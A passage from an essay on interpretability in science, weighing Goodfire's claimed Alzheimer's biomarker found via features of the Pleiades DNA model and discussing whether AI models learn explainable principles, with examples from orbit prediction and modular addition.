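The strongest claim to a discovery is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026). Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. It then built a classifier on Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

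Prima Mente wanted to know which signals the classifier used because, according to Goodfire, there were too many candidates to validate by experiment. Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that Pleiades represents both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

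This led to a testable prediction, that fragment lengths alone should help to identify people with Alzheimer's. The researchers computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the original group and kept the 11 measures that the selection procedure chose at least 90% of the time. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, combined these 11 into a diagnosis. The researchers then tested it on 25 people from a different cohort, and did the same with two kinds of signal from earlier studies:

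| Signals used | AUROC on the new cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so fragment length probably contains some information about who has the disease. The second cohort matters because, with 2,478 candidates and 81 people, some measures would have fitted the original group by chance. But the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, and 25 people are too few to show that length is the better signal. The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

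Although the cohort was independent, Goodfire ran the test itself and published it on its own website. Goodfire says that validation on larger groups is under way, and acknowledges that fragment length might reflect differences in how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

Ordinary statistics could have found this signal. The final model is a logistic regression on fragment lengths, which researchers can measure without Pleiades and already use to detect cancer early. According to Goodfire, however, nobody had systematically tried these measures for Alzheimer's, and its own researchers had expected a different signal. Interpretability helped researchers choose what to test first, which is valuable if the signal holds up in larger groups.

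### Prediction without understanding

Even a confirmed biomarker would not explain why the disease changes the length of DNA fragments. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that AI is separating prediction from explanation, which used to come together in science. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations both predicted the shape of a nerve impulse and explained how the flow of sodium and potassium produces it. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but gives people no simple theory to reason with.

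The essay's best evidence is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the gravitational forces, the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they examined. The transformer had learned a patchwork of rules that worked for orbits like those in its training data. Newton's law, by contrast, also covers falling apples and tides, and engineers can use it to send a rocket to the moon.

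The reply is that interpretability can supply the missing explanation by finding the principles inside such models. The essay mentions one attempt, in which researchers trained an SAE on a transformer that models recordings of brain activity. It calls it ironic that scientists now need models of their models. The irony isn't a strong objection, because a network is much easier to study than a brain, since researchers can record every activation exactly and repeat any intervention.

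The orbit experiment also shows a harder problem: interpretability can only extract a principle if the network has learned one. Vafa's transformer learned a patchwork, so even a perfect account of it would describe only that patchwork. Some networks do learn something compact. Nanda and colleagues reduced a network's method for modular addition to a short formula, although the mathematics was already familiar. Researchers have so far found nothing that compact in the scientific models. AlphaZero's concepts are vectors with example positions, which Schut and colleagues could describe only roughly in words. InterPLM's features show where a pattern occurs in a protein, and the work on Pleiades identified a variable worth measuring. Biologists would still need experiments to work out the mechanism behind either one.
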